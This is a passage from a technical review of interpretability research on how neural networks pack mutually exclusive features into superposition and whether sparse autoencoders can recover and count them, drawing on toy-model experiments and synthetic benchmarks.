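- If every active feature except the root must have an active parent, it takes about 16 bits.
- If siblings also exclude each other, the 11 features form a single path from the root to a leaf, and the pattern takes 10 bits.

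The parent rule therefore accounts for most of the reduction. But naming one leaf out of 1,024 also takes 10 bits with no tree at all. The ancestors add no bits, because the leaf implies them. In the result of Baraniuk and colleagues, k includes all the active ancestors, so a requirement of order k doesn't mean that leaves take less capacity to represent. Hierarchy lets a network represent "dog" and "animal" alongside "poodle" with little extra capacity, but it doesn't change the number of bits needed to pick out a poodle.

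The result also depends on each parent having few children. If each parent has b children, with b large, the number of allowed patterns is roughly (e·b)ᵏ, so the number of dimensions needed per active feature still grows with log b. For a parent such as "dog", with a hundred breeds, most of those dimensions are needed to specify the breed. Making siblings exclusive removes the factor e, the same reduction as in separate groups.

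In simulations on signals of length 1,024, the tree-based method of Baraniuk and colleagues achieved near-perfect recovery from about 3k measurements, while a standard method needed about 5k. Doubling the signal length increased the standard method's requirement by about k and left the tree-based method's unchanged. But the tree-based method works in rounds and forces each intermediate estimate to fit the tree. A ReLU readout that treats each feature separately has no such step, so it can't be expected to achieve the same saving.

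### Reusing dimensions under exclusive parents

Exclusivity is most valuable between parents because it lets their children share dimensions. Suppose there are 100 parents with 100 children each. The network uses 200 directions, all at right angles to each other. Each parent has its own direction, and all the parents share the other 100, called slots. The network represents each child as its parent's direction plus one slot, so "poodle" might be "dog" plus slot 17 and "sparrow" might be "bird" plus slot 17.

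To read a child, the network adds the matches for its parent and its slot, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU:

ReLU(parent + slot − 1)

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives this formula for a neuron that computes a logical AND. If "beagle" is "dog" plus slot 18, the readout for "poodle" behaves as follows.

| Active features | Match with "dog" | Match with slot 17 | Reading of "poodle" | Correct value |
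|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beagle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beagle and sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scheme fits 10,000 children, or leaves, into 200 dimensions. After rescaling to length one, no two leaves overlap by more than 0.5. If only one leaf is active at a time, this capacity alone isn't remarkable, because by the random-direction formula about 148 dimensions are enough for 10,000 exclusive features with overlaps of that size.

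The shared slots help much more when siblings can be active together and only the parents have to exclude each other. If "dog" is active at strength 1, any combination of its 100 children can be active, and each can be read correctly because the slots are at right angles. A threshold readout that allowed all combinations of 10,000 features would need 10,000 dimensions, since the total leakage into each reading has to stay below the feature's own signal. Exclusive parents reduce this to 200. The 200 dimensions aren't wasteful, since one active parent and any subset of its children give 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 107 bits.

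The formula also preserves graded values. If the parent's match is exactly 1 and a child has the value 0.3, it gives 1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.3. If the parent is absent and a child of a different parent uses the same slot at 0.3, it gives 0 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which the ReLU turns into zero. Siblings packed closely into one exclusive group can't keep their graded values this way, because the threshold that removes their leaks also distorts those values. Here the parent's value distinguishes the child from a leak, so the threshold can remove leaks without reducing the child's value. The parent's value must be reliable, though, because if the match for "dog" is only 0.8, every child of "dog" loses 0.2.

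When two parents are active, one parent can be wrongly paired with the other's slot. In the last row of the table, "dog" from the beagle and slot 17 from the sparrow together look like a poodle. With k active leaves under different parents and in different slots, all k² combinations of parent and slot read as active. A passage about both dogs and birds would therefore produce false features unless the network separates the two animals in some other way, for example by representing them at different token positions.

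*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a hypothetical example that works the same way, in which 100 neurons each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Other directions represent the kind of text, and later layers can use them to distinguish between a neuron's two features. With two exclusive parents and 100 slots, the 100 neurons represent 200 features. Each further kind of text that never mixes with the others would add another 100. The study doesn't identify such a set of neurons in a trained model.

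The parent and slot directions don't have to be at right angles. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions a layer needs so that a threshold on the sum of two matches can compute the AND of every pair of features. They assumed m on/off features with random directions, of which a random set of k are active. When k is very small compared with m, the answer lies between 2 and 16 times k·ln m:

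| Requirement | Threshold halfway between one match and two | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors goes to zero | 16 k ln m | 4 k ln m |
| All outputs are almost always correct | 8 k ln m | 2 k ln m |

The best threshold lies above the halfway point because pairs with one active feature are far more common than pairs with two. The first requirement is stricter than the second because many pairs share the same readings, so one unusual input can cause many errors at once and raise the average.

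Reading all pairs of features therefore requires a width of the same order as representing the features individually. This makes shared slots plausible in a network that also uses superposition for everything else. However, Li and colleagues' proofs apply in the limit of many active features and don't cover exclusive groups or false combinations. For example, if the beagle and sparrow features are active, "dog" and slot 17 are too, so their AND is correctly 1 even though there is no poodle.

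### Superposition or composition

Whether shared slots count as superposition depends on what the slots mean. If slot 17 means "young" under every parent, the network has 200 features in 200 dimensions, and "young dog" combines two of them. Olah calls this composition. If slot 17 means "poodle" under "dog" and "sparrow" under "bird", the slot has no single meaning, and the network represents 10,000 separate children, plus their parents, in 200 dimensions. This is superposition. The directions and readouts are the same in both cases.

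Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. A layer that stores m bits can hold only m features that combine freely, because n such features have 2ⁿ combinations. If the features never combine, the number it can hold grows exponentially with m, but reading them takes a nonlinear step. Real features fall between these two cases. Many exclude one another, which leaves unused combinations where a network can store something else. The shared slots use these combinations, since "dog" and "bird" never occur together and one slot can represent either.

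The two strategies can also occur together. In an example Olah borrows from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, colours share neurons with other colours and shapes share neurons with other shapes, while any colour can combine with any shape. Each group is in superposition because its members exclude one another, and combining the two groups is composition. A network could compress 100 parents and 100 slots in the same way if the slots have fixed meanings and are also mutually exclusive. At overlaps of up to 0.5, each group would fit into 74 dimensions, for a total of 148.

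A successful readout doesn't show whether a network has a separate feature for a concept or combines other features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes that a linear classifier trained to detect red triangles can succeed by adding the directions for "red" and "triangle", even if the network has no separate feature for red triangles. The paper describes a similar ambiguity for the word "Die", which is common in both German and Dutch and also occurs in English. A neuron for "Die" in Dutch could add a feature for the token to a feature for the language, and the result could be called either a separate feature or a combination. Counting every readable combination as a feature would greatly overstate a layer's capacity.

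A better test is whether a slot has the same effect under different parents. If slot 17 means "young" under both "dog" and "bird", a later layer can apply what it learns about young dogs to young birds. If the slot means "poodle" under "dog" and "sparrow" under "bird", the same transfer causes errors, and later layers have to use the parent to interpret the slot.

Under either description, sharing slots limits what a linear readout can distinguish. Let "robin" be "bird" plus slot 18. Poodle and robin together then contain the same directions as beagle and sparrow together, so any linear readout's scores for the first pair have the same sum as its scores for the second. No neuron with a single threshold can therefore respond to poodles and robins but ignore beagles and sparrows. To make that distinction, the network has to recover the leaves first and combine them in a later step, or give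 some of them their own dimensions.

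## Controlled experiments: small networks trained on exclusive features

The calculations so far identify layouts of directions that would work, but a network has to find its layout through training. Several research groups have trained the standard toy model on artificial inputs in which some features never occur together, and the model usually learns a layout that takes advantage of this. It is harder to say how much accuracy exclusivity adds, because none of the experiments compared exclusive features with independent ones of the same frequency. Simple arithmetic can supply some of the missing comparisons.

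### Exclusive pairs become opposite directions

Elhage and colleagues built their inputs from small sets of features. In what they call an anticorrelated set, all the features are zero with probability S. Otherwise, one feature is picked at random and given a value between 0 and 1, so the set is an exclusive group. In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether all the features are active or none are, and each active feature takes its own random value.

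Several networks with two dimensions, trained on two pairs of anticorrelated features, stored the features of each pair in opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles to each other. When the features in each pair were correlated instead, the networks placed them at right angles, so each feature overlapped with the other pair and not with its partner. With three correlated pairs, the six features formed a hexagon in which partners were adjacent.

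A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose two features share one dimension and their active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the total squared error, averaged over inputs where at least one of the two is active.

| Layout | Features always active together | Features never active together |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0.333 | 0 |
| Same direction | 0.083 | 0.167 |

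In the same-direction layout, the network reconstructs each feature as half of the pair's sum. This is a reasonable estimate if the two features always occur together, whereas opposite directions would make their values cancel. Elhage and colleagues saw this layout when they made three correlated pairs of features more common. Below a frequency of about 5%, all six features kept their own directions. Between about 25% and 50%, each pair had merged into a single direction that stored only the sum.

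Antipodal pairs also form without exclusivity, so their presence alone doesn't show that exclusivity had an effect. In the same paper's opening example, the features are independent, and at 80% sparsity four of them formed two antipodal pairs. Prieto and colleagues also found antipodal pairs in networks trained on 12 non-exclusive features whose correlations follow a cycle, like those of the months. The pairs formed when the networks had six to ten dimensions. With fewer than six, the features lay on a circle in the order of the cycle, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension.

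In the experiment by Elhage and colleagues, exclusivity changes which features pair up. Four features can form two pairs in three ways, so if nothing distinguished them, exclusive features would end up opposite each other in about a third of runs. In the experiment, they usually did. Elhage and colleagues wanted to learn, in part, whether different models would combine the same features in one neuron. If the combinations were random, researchers could detect such neurons by comparing models. Exclusivity makes the combinations predictable, so the comparison could miss these neurons.

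The experiment has no control with matched frequencies. At a given S, each member of an exclusive pair is active with probability (1 − S)/2, half as often as an independent feature. At S = 0.8, the exclusive features are each active 10% of the time, and the antipodal layout recovers them perfectly. By the earlier formula, the same layout would leave 5.4% of the variance unexplained for independent features active 10% of the time, and only 0.5% for those active 1% of the time. For rare features, a matched control would probably give almost the same result as the experiment.

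The benefit also depends on the ReLU. For two sparse, independent features on one dimension, Shi and colleagues report that the best linear readout reaches an R² of only 0.5, while the R² of a ReLU readout approaches 1 as the features become rarer. Making the features exclusive raises the linear readout's R² only slightly, to 0.56 for on/off features that are each active 10% of the time.

One of the experiments on correlated features resembles the scheme in which children of different parents share slots. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two correlated sets of ten features. The network gave the features within each set, which tend to occur together, directions nearly at right angles to one another. Each set therefore used all ten dimensions, and the two sets shared them. The sets were independent and sometimes active at once, and Elhage and colleagues did not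 train a version in which the sets were mutually exclusive.

### Graded exclusive features in a plane

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied how many exclusive features fit in two dimensions when each input has exactly one active feature, with a value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Because two features are never active at once, they can't interfere with each other that way, and every error comes from leaks or from the threshold that suppresses them.

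Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and searched it for critical points, which are settings of the weights and biases where the slope of the loss is zero. Training can settle at such a point or slow down near it. Regular polygons with 5 to 8 vertices are critical points, with one feature direction pointing to each vertex and any leftover features at length zero. The square, made of two antipodal pairs, is also a critical point. From 9 to 203 vertices, they found critical polygons only when the number of vertices was a multiple of 4.

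With four features, the square has a loss of zero. With six features, the losses are:

- **square, two features left out:** 0.111
- **pentagon, one left out:** 0.0687
- **pentagon, with a constant output equal to the average value of the missing feature:** 0.0618
- **hexagon, all six stored:** 0.0482

The table below lists the errors the formula gives for each polygon. The last column converts the total benefit into the number of perfectly stored features that would reduce the loss by the same amount. For comparison, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.333. The hexagon is best overall, but its error per feature is higher than the pentagon's.

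| Vertices | Remaining error per stored feature, compared with ignoring it | Equivalent number of perfect features |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 4.8 |
| 6 | 14% | 5.1 |
| 7 | 25% | 5.3 |
| 8 | 35% | 5.2 |

The benefit levels off at a little over five features. Beyond seven vertices, storing another feature harms the others more than it helps. With eight features, arranging seven in a heptagon and leaving one out gives a loss of 0.1145, slightly lower than the octagon's 0.1155.

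The hexagon loses accuracy by distorting true values and by leaking between neighbouring features. Each direction has a squared length of 1.74, and each bias is −0.62. A true value of 1 then reads as 1.13, and true values below 0.35 read as zero. A value of 0.5 reads as 0.25, and so does an absent feature whose neighbour is active at full strength. The best setting allows some of this leakage because a threshold strong enough to remove it completely would also cut more from the true values, raising the remaining error from 14% to about 22% even with the best choice of lengths.

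A network can reach a lower loss without making more features recoverable. If the readout must reach an R² of 0.95, the square passes with four features, the pentagon narrowly fails with five, at 0.94, and the hexagon fails with six, at 0.83. Without noise, two dimensions can hold any number of exclusive on/off features, but only four or five graded ones at roughly this standard.

Training did not always reach the best polygon. Chen and colleagues started networks near a square with some noise and trained them on 1,000 examples with six features. Some moved to a pentagon, but none moved from a pentagon to a hexagon. They also sampled weight settings at random, favouring those that fit the data well. With more than about 600 to 700 examples, most of these samples were hexagons, so a better layout was available that ordinary training did not reach in these runs.

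Chen and colleagues describe their data as the limit of very sparse features, which makes the role of exclusivity hard to isolate. When independent features are rare enough, almost every input that contains any of them contains only one, so the same loss formula applies to them. The formula also applies to exclusive features that occur often. In the six-feature data, each feature is active on one input in six, and six independent features at that frequency would produce two or more active features on 26% of inputs. Chen and colleagues did not train on such inputs, so their results do not include the loss those inputs would add.

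Elhage and colleagues note that networks will not arrange six independent features in a hexagon like the one their correlated pairs formed. This does not clearly supply the missing comparison. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon for very rare independent features, according to the formula of Chen and colleagues, so the absence of hexagons could come from less sparse features or from imperfect training. Elhage and colleagues say that networks with two dimensions are hard to train, and for some of their polygon experiments they trained each network several times and kept the best result.

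### Memorised examples on a circle

Much larger polygons appear when the exclusive items are either on or off, like the training examples that Henighan and colleagues' networks memorised. Each of the 10,000 possible features had a 0.1% chance of being active, so an example had about ten active features. The researchers rescaled every example to length one. Two examples shared an active feature only about 1% of the time, so most pairs were at right angles.

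Each input was a single example, so the examples were mutually exclusive. The compressed representations of T examples formed a regular polygon with T vertices, while the directions of the individual features looked disordered. The ten or so active features of an example always appeared at the same strengths, so the network did not need to measure graded values.

The regular pattern held for up to about 700 examples. Jermyn, who repeated the experiment for the same publication, saw it break down at about 100. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the difference. Even the lower figure is about twenty times the number of graded features that fit in a plane with good accuracy.

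A regular polygon does not guarantee exact recovery. This model can magnify the small gap between neighbours only if the representations are long. Reproducing an example exactly while keeping its neighbours' features at zero requires a length of at least 7 for 30 examples, 22 for 100 and 158 for 700. But training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the representations were longest with about 30 examples. This suggests that with hundreds of examples the network still spaced the representations evenly but could no longer reproduce the examples exactly.

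The number of examples a network memorises is also a poor guide to how many features it can use, because the network recognises fixed combinations and has not learned to detect the individual features in them. A network that always outputs zero would have a loss of 1. For data sets of intermediate size, the loss on new inputs was about 1.01 in the original runs and as high as 5,000 in Jermyn's. Jermyn found that networks began to learn real features, the five that form the pentagon, once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. In a data set of 30,000 examples, one example that appeared five times took the place of one of these features, so a memorised example and a feature can compete for the same space.

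Tight packing on a circle works only if the examples never occur together. The experiment didn't test combined examples, but the result follows from the geometry. Suppose 100 examples lie in order around the circle and the network receives the sum of examples 10 and 20. Their representations add up to an arrow that points at example 15, so the readout would output the features of example 15 and its neighbours, none of which are present. The representations of two opposite examples would sum to zero.

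The network without a ReLU described earlier, from an informal forum post in 2025, falls between the two cases. When inputs never overlapped, more than 50 of its 100 graded features gave the largest reading when active. The experimenters found no clear upper limit, but they had spent only about 30 hours on the work and said they were not confident in the findings. A feature failed when a neighbouring direction was slightly too long. With 100 evenly spaced directions, an excess of 0.2% is enough for the neighbour to give the larger reading. The test ignored false readings and did not require accurate values, so its count is not comparable with the four or five graded features above.

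### Two groups in twelve dimensions

Language models have many features active at once, which the experiments in a plane all reproduce poorly. Huang and Hahn came closer by training the toy model on several exclusive groups together. Their main experiment had two groups of 20 features and 12 hidden dimensions. On each input, each group independently had one active feature with probability 75% and none otherwise. Active values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

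The trained network kept the two groups at right angles, each in its own five-dimensional subspace, and left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. This is the layout recommended in theory for groups of mutually exclusive features, and it mattered here because the two groups were active together on 56% of inputs.

Five dimensions have more room per dimension than a plane does. A five-dimensional cube centred at the origin has 16 corners with an even number of negative coordinates. When the vectors to these corners are rescaled to length one, no two have a dot product above 0.2. In a plane, even five directions must include a pair with a dot product of at least 0.31. Fitting 20 graded features into five dimensions with a modest error is therefore plausible, although it would be impossible in two.

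Huang and Hahn also varied the number and size of the groups, keeping each group active 75% of the time.

| Group sizes | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Frequency of each feature | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 3.3 | 3.75% | 5.9% |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 4.0 | 15% or 5% | 16.6% |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 3.3 | 15% or 5% | 6.6% |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 2.5 | 15% or 5% | 1.6% |
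| 80, 80 | 32 | 5.0 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 6.3 | 0.5% to 1.9% | 3.3% |

The two largest networks stored the most features per dimension and still had small errors. This fits the theory that packing becomes more efficient as a group gets more dimensions. But the features in these networks were also much rarer, and rarity helps independent features too, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from exclusivity.

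In the runs with four groups and 16 dimensions, many features within the same group were also at right angles, so the network did not overlap exclusive features when it had room to separate them. With ten dimensions, it could no longer give every group its own subspace, so the two groups of 15 overlapped and the unexplained variance rose to 16.6%.

### Is exclusivity more fundamental than sparsity?

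Huang and Hahn's best evidence for calling exclusivity more fundamental than sparsity is that training repeatedly separated the groups and overlapped the features within them. If only the frequency of individual features mattered, two features from the same group should have been no more likely to overlap than two from different groups. So exclusivity affects which features share dimensions.

The claim that it is more fundamental needs a stronger test, because all of their toy networks trained on exclusive groups. No run removed exclusivity while keeping feature frequencies fixed. The closest they came was to change how often a whole group was inactive, with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions:

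| Inputs on which a group is inactive | Frequency of each feature | Inputs with both groups active | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 100% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 3.75% | 56% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 1.25% | 6% | 3.5% |

The main experiment, in the second row, has about twice the error of the rows on either side. Huang and Hahn say they trained the other three networks until convergence, so the main network may have stopped at a worse solution. It also used only 10 of its 12 dimensions. It could therefore probably have achieved an error below 5.9%.

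These runs varied feature frequency but kept the features within each group mutually exclusive. The error depended little on frequency, but the layout changed. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, the two groups were no longer completely at right angles. Features in different groups are independent, so rarity alone was enough to make the network overlap some of them.

Huang and Hahn explain this overlap differently. They argue that as the groups become less active, features in different groups occur together less often and come closer to being mutually exclusive. This description is reasonable, but it weakens the contrast with sparsity. If "nearly exclusive" includes independent features that are rarely active together, then sparsity is one way to produce near-exclusivity, and the claim is only that superposition works when features seldom occur together.

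The run with four groups in ten dimensions suggests that feature frequency matters separately from exclusivity. All four groups were equally exclusive and equally often active, yet the network overlapped the two groups of 15, whose features were each active 5% of the time, and not the two groups of 5, whose features were each active 15% of the time. Huang and Hahn attribute this to the lower frequency, but the larger groups also need more dimensions, so group size could be part of the reason.

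Large exclusive groups are a poor test of the claim because their members can't be common. In a group of 20, each member is active on at most 5% of inputs on average, even if every input activates one of them. Pairs whose members are each active half the time would separate the two conditions better, because an antipodal layout would leave 40% of the variance unexplained for independent features at that frequency. Sparsity alone is enough for rare features, as the earlier cost table shows, so neither condition is necessary for superposition.

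A direct control for the main experiment would activate each of the 40 features independently on 3.75% of inputs. Two or more of a group's 20 features would then be active together on about 17% of inputs, which never happens in the main experiment. Across all 40 features, the average number of pairs active together would rise from 0.56 to 1.10 per input. The other baseline, in which siblings share a parent but don't exclude each other, would give a similar rate of overlap within a group. If each parent is active on 75% of inputs and each of its 20 children is then active with a probability of 5%, two or more children are active on about 20% of inputs.

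Superposition would still be possible at this frequency if the features were independent. With 20 dimensions, a network could store all 40 features as antipodal pairs and leave only 1.9% of their variance unexplained. With 12 dimensions, the exclusive groups leave about 3% to 6% unexplained, but how much worse independent features would do is still unknown. One more training run of the same small network, with the same feature frequencies but without the exclusivity, would answer this.

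## Recovery tests: can exclusive features be found and counted?

The experimenters chose the features for the toy networks, so they knew how many there were. For a language model, researchers have to estimate the number with tools, mostly SAEs. They often count each latent, a direction in the SAE's dictionary, as one feature. If SAEs merge, split or mix exclusive features, that count is wrong, and so is any capacity figure based on it. Tests on artificial data can reveal such errors.

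### Exclusive pairs recovered as combinations

In an informal experiment posted on a forum in 2024, researchers trained the standard toy model on two exclusive pairs of features, which we can think of as colours (red and blue) and shapes (circle and square). Every input had one colour and one shape. The network had two dimensions and stored the features of each pair in opposite directions, with the pairs at right angles to each other.

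Each feature was active on half of the inputs. If features that common were independent, collisions would cancel most of the benefit of this layout. The result therefore supports Huang and Hahn's view that exclusivity allows superposition without sparsity, although the researchers did not train a control network on independent features.

They then trained SAEs on the network's activations to see whether the SAEs would recover the four features. Most learned combinations instead, such as "red circle" and "blue square". When colour and shape always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs with the same settings found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned combinations even more consistently.

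Combinations of one feature from each pair exclude one another, so two exclusive pairs look like one exclusive group of four. Here the number of combinations equals the number of features, but two groups of 20 features would have 400 combinations and only 40 features.

### What the activations can and cannot determine

Readers of the post objected that an SAE receives only the activations, and a different set of features could have produced the same activations. How much this objection weakens the result depends on the data. Suppose red points right, blue points left, circle points up, and square points down.

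If colour and shape are equally strong, every activation lies on a diagonal. Four mutually exclusive features along the diagonals would produce the same activations, with one feature active at a time instead of two. No method could distinguish these two descriptions using only the activations, and the researchers accepted this objection for this data set.

If the strengths vary independently, the activations fill a square evenly. An activation's horizontal position then gives no information about its vertical position, but its position along one diagonal limits its position along the other, because a point at the far end of one diagonal must be at the middle of the other. A method that searches for independent directions could therefore find the original axes, so the objection does not explain why the SAEs missed them.

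The training objective does explain it. These SAEs are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of their latents' values. The table compares the average sum for the original features and for the combinations, assuming both reconstruct the activations perfectly.

| Data | Original features | Combinations | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape equally strong | 1.00 | 0.71 | Mostly combinations |
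| Strengths vary independently | 1.00 | 0.94 | Almost always combinations |
| Only a colour or only a shape on 75% of inputs | 0.63 | 0.77 | Sometimes the original features |

In the last row, the original features have the lower penalty, but the SAEs did not find them reliably. Training probably converged to worse solutions than were available, since neither the ambiguity nor the objective explains this failure. One reader suspected that this is more likely with such a small model.

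Even if a method finds the right axes, the number of features can remain ambiguous. The horizontal axis could represent two exclusive features or one quantity that can be positive or negative. The activations are identical in both cases, so only the way later layers use them can determine whether to count one feature or two.

### Too few active latents

Many SAEs have a fixed average number of active latents per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested what happens when this number is too small. They used five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

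An SAE with a budget of 2 recovered all five features. Another SAE started at the correct solution with a budget of 1.8, but training moved it away. Its latents for four of the features each picked up a positive component of the fifth, shared feature. When the correlation was −0.4, that component was negative. Stronger correlations caused more mixing, and there was none when the correlation was zero.

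Mixing improves the reconstruction because one latent can stand in for parts of several features. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with a budget of 5 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same budget. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that the budgets of most publicly available SAEs are too small, so this problem may affect many counts in real models.

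The experiment tested features that were anticorrelated but not mutually exclusive. At a correlation of −0.4, two features that are each active 40% of the time occur together on about 6% of inputs. Mutual exclusivity would require a correlation of −0.67. The accompanying proof, which covers two features and one active latent, also applies only if the features sometimes occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter". But rare exclusive features have correlations close to zero, and judging by the pattern in their own results, latents should mix such features very little. Exclusivity could even reduce mixing. If "dog" is active on 2% of inputs and each of two breeds is independently active on half of those, the breeds have a correlation of +0.49.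 If the breeds are equally frequent but never occur together, their correlation is −0.01. Each breed's correlation with "dog" is 0.70 in both cases, so a latent could still mix a breed with "dog".

### Sixteen thousand features with exclusive siblings

SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, includes fully exclusive features on a much larger scale. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children, at most one of which is active at a time.

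The generator switches off children that have no active parent or lose to a competing sibling, which makes children rarer. To compensate, it divides each child's starting probability by the parent's frequency and multiplies the result by 1 plus the expected number of competing siblings. If four children should each be active on 20% of their parent's inputs, the starting probability becomes 0.2 × 1.6 = 32%, and after the competition each child is active on 19.7% of those inputs.

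The correction fails if the target frequencies of exclusive siblings add up to more than their parent's frequency. In the standard data set, target frequencies are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of rank, and the features fill the trees level by level. A child often has about four times its parent's rank, and so roughly half its frequency. Four such siblings would together have to be active on nearly twice as many inputs as their parent, which means that many children must be active less often than intended.

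Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several types of SAE with 4,096 latents and tested each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that are detected. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features more accurately than the SAEs did.

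This does not show that exclusivity caused the errors, because none of the comparisons removed it. The benchmark is also of little use for studying how exclusivity affects capacity, because its feature directions are not learned. The generator picks them at random and then pushes them apart, whether or not the features are siblings. Siblings therefore overlap no more than unrelated features do, whereas the trained toy networks packed exclusive features into shared dimensions.

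Good reconstruction doesn't validate a feature count either. On SynthSAEBench, the type of SAE that reconstructed best was poor at recovering features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance in data made from 3,200 features, yet recovered almost none of them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 SAEs on 64-dimensional data made from 256 features, some of them in parent–child pairs. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full set, and on average under 4% of the features had a close match. The same failure occurred without any parent–child pairs, so hierarchy was not the main cause.

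### Why features split

Larger SAEs often replace one latent with several similar ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, can split into one for base64 digits and one for base64 letters. Whether these latents should count as separate features depends on why the split occurs.

The siblings may be the real features, which a small SAE merges because it has too few latents. In that case, the largest SAE would give the best count. Alternatively, each sibling may combine a parent with something else, as "red circle" combines a colour with a shape, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Splitting would then inflate the count.

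Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the training objective can cause splitting by itself. When an SAE is penalised for the sum of its latents' values, the best dictionary never contains a latent that is active only while another one is, so it can't contain both "base64" and "digits in base64". As the dictionary grows, it keeps dividing categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent, so the count does not settle at the number of underlying features. Exclusivity alone is not the obstacle, because exclusive features are stable solutions if their directions are at right angles, or at any angles if the whole group is absent on at least half of the inputs.

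Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion for SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead. They prove that only one efficient set of features can explain the activations, but the proof assumes that every combination of features occurs, so it doesn't cover exclusive groups. Another of their theorems, however, covers families in which exactly one of two children is active whenever the parent is. In that case, a large enough SAE with a suitable number of active latents identifies when the common parents and their children are active. Known failures, such as folding a parent into its children's latents, should therefore disappear in larger SAEs.

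However, the theorem does not guarantee that an SAE finds the right directions. Since "poodle" never occurs without "dog", an SAE can subtract some of the "dog" direction from "poodle" and compensate by raising the value of "dog". Suppose "dog", "poodle" and "beagle" are really at right angles, and the SAE subtracts the whole "dog" direction from both breeds. The learned directions for the breeds then have a dot product of 0.5 after rescaling to unit length. A researcher would count the features correctly but wrongly conclude that the breeds share dimensions.

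Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, so most features did not simply split. They also looked for a parent feature, "begins with *a*", whose children are exclusive two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "as". The parent became harder to find as the SAEs grew, then easier again at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that having too few active latents causes much of the splitting.

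### Twenty features or one

Even with a perfect tool for finding features, the count would depend on how a feature is defined. A group of 20 exclusive features could count as 20 features or as one feature with 20 possible values. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for such cases. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. If no such division exists, the feature is irreducible and counts as one.

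Their example of parts that are never active together is "breed of dog", with a separate dimension for each breed. By this rule, 20 breeds are 20 features. But they treat the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, as a single irreducible feature, even though days, like breeds, are mutually exclusive.

Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is partly by how its inputs are laid out. They find the largest share of inputs that lie close to a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space. A high share means the feature divides easily.

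- With 20 breeds in 20 separate dimensions, a slice can contain all but one of them, or 95%.
- With seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle, a line can pass through only two, or 29%.
- In Huang and Hahn's toy network, which packs 20 exclusive features into five dimensions, a slice can always contain four of the directions, or 20%. It can contain more only if some of the directions line up.

An exclusive group therefore looks like 20 features when each member has its own dimension, and more like one when the members share dimensions. This fits Huang and Hahn's remark that each of their groups can be thought of as one irreducible feature. The rule is a poor way to measure capacity, because a network appears to have fewer exclusive features the more tightly it packs them.

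A continuous quantity doesn't divide naturally into a set number of values. Engels and colleagues found that the language model Mistral 7B placed "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday on the weekday circle, and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. So the number of values a readout can distinguish depends on how finely it divides the circle.

SAEs can make such a quantity look like an exclusive group. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the SAEs could use dozens of latents, each active on a short arc. Latents for distant arcs are never active together, although the circle is a single quantity. In a simulation where one very common feature could absorb latents like this, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues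 leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In their tests, SAEs stopped adding latents early when the points also varied in distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues found this kind of variation for weekdays in the language model GPT-2.

Researchers may be able to correct for this by grouping latents after training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used artificial data with known multidimensional features and modelled which latents tended to be active together. The resulting groups matched the true features, so a researcher could count groups instead of latents.

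For Huang and Hahn's network, with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the choice changes the capacity figure by a factor of more than 200:

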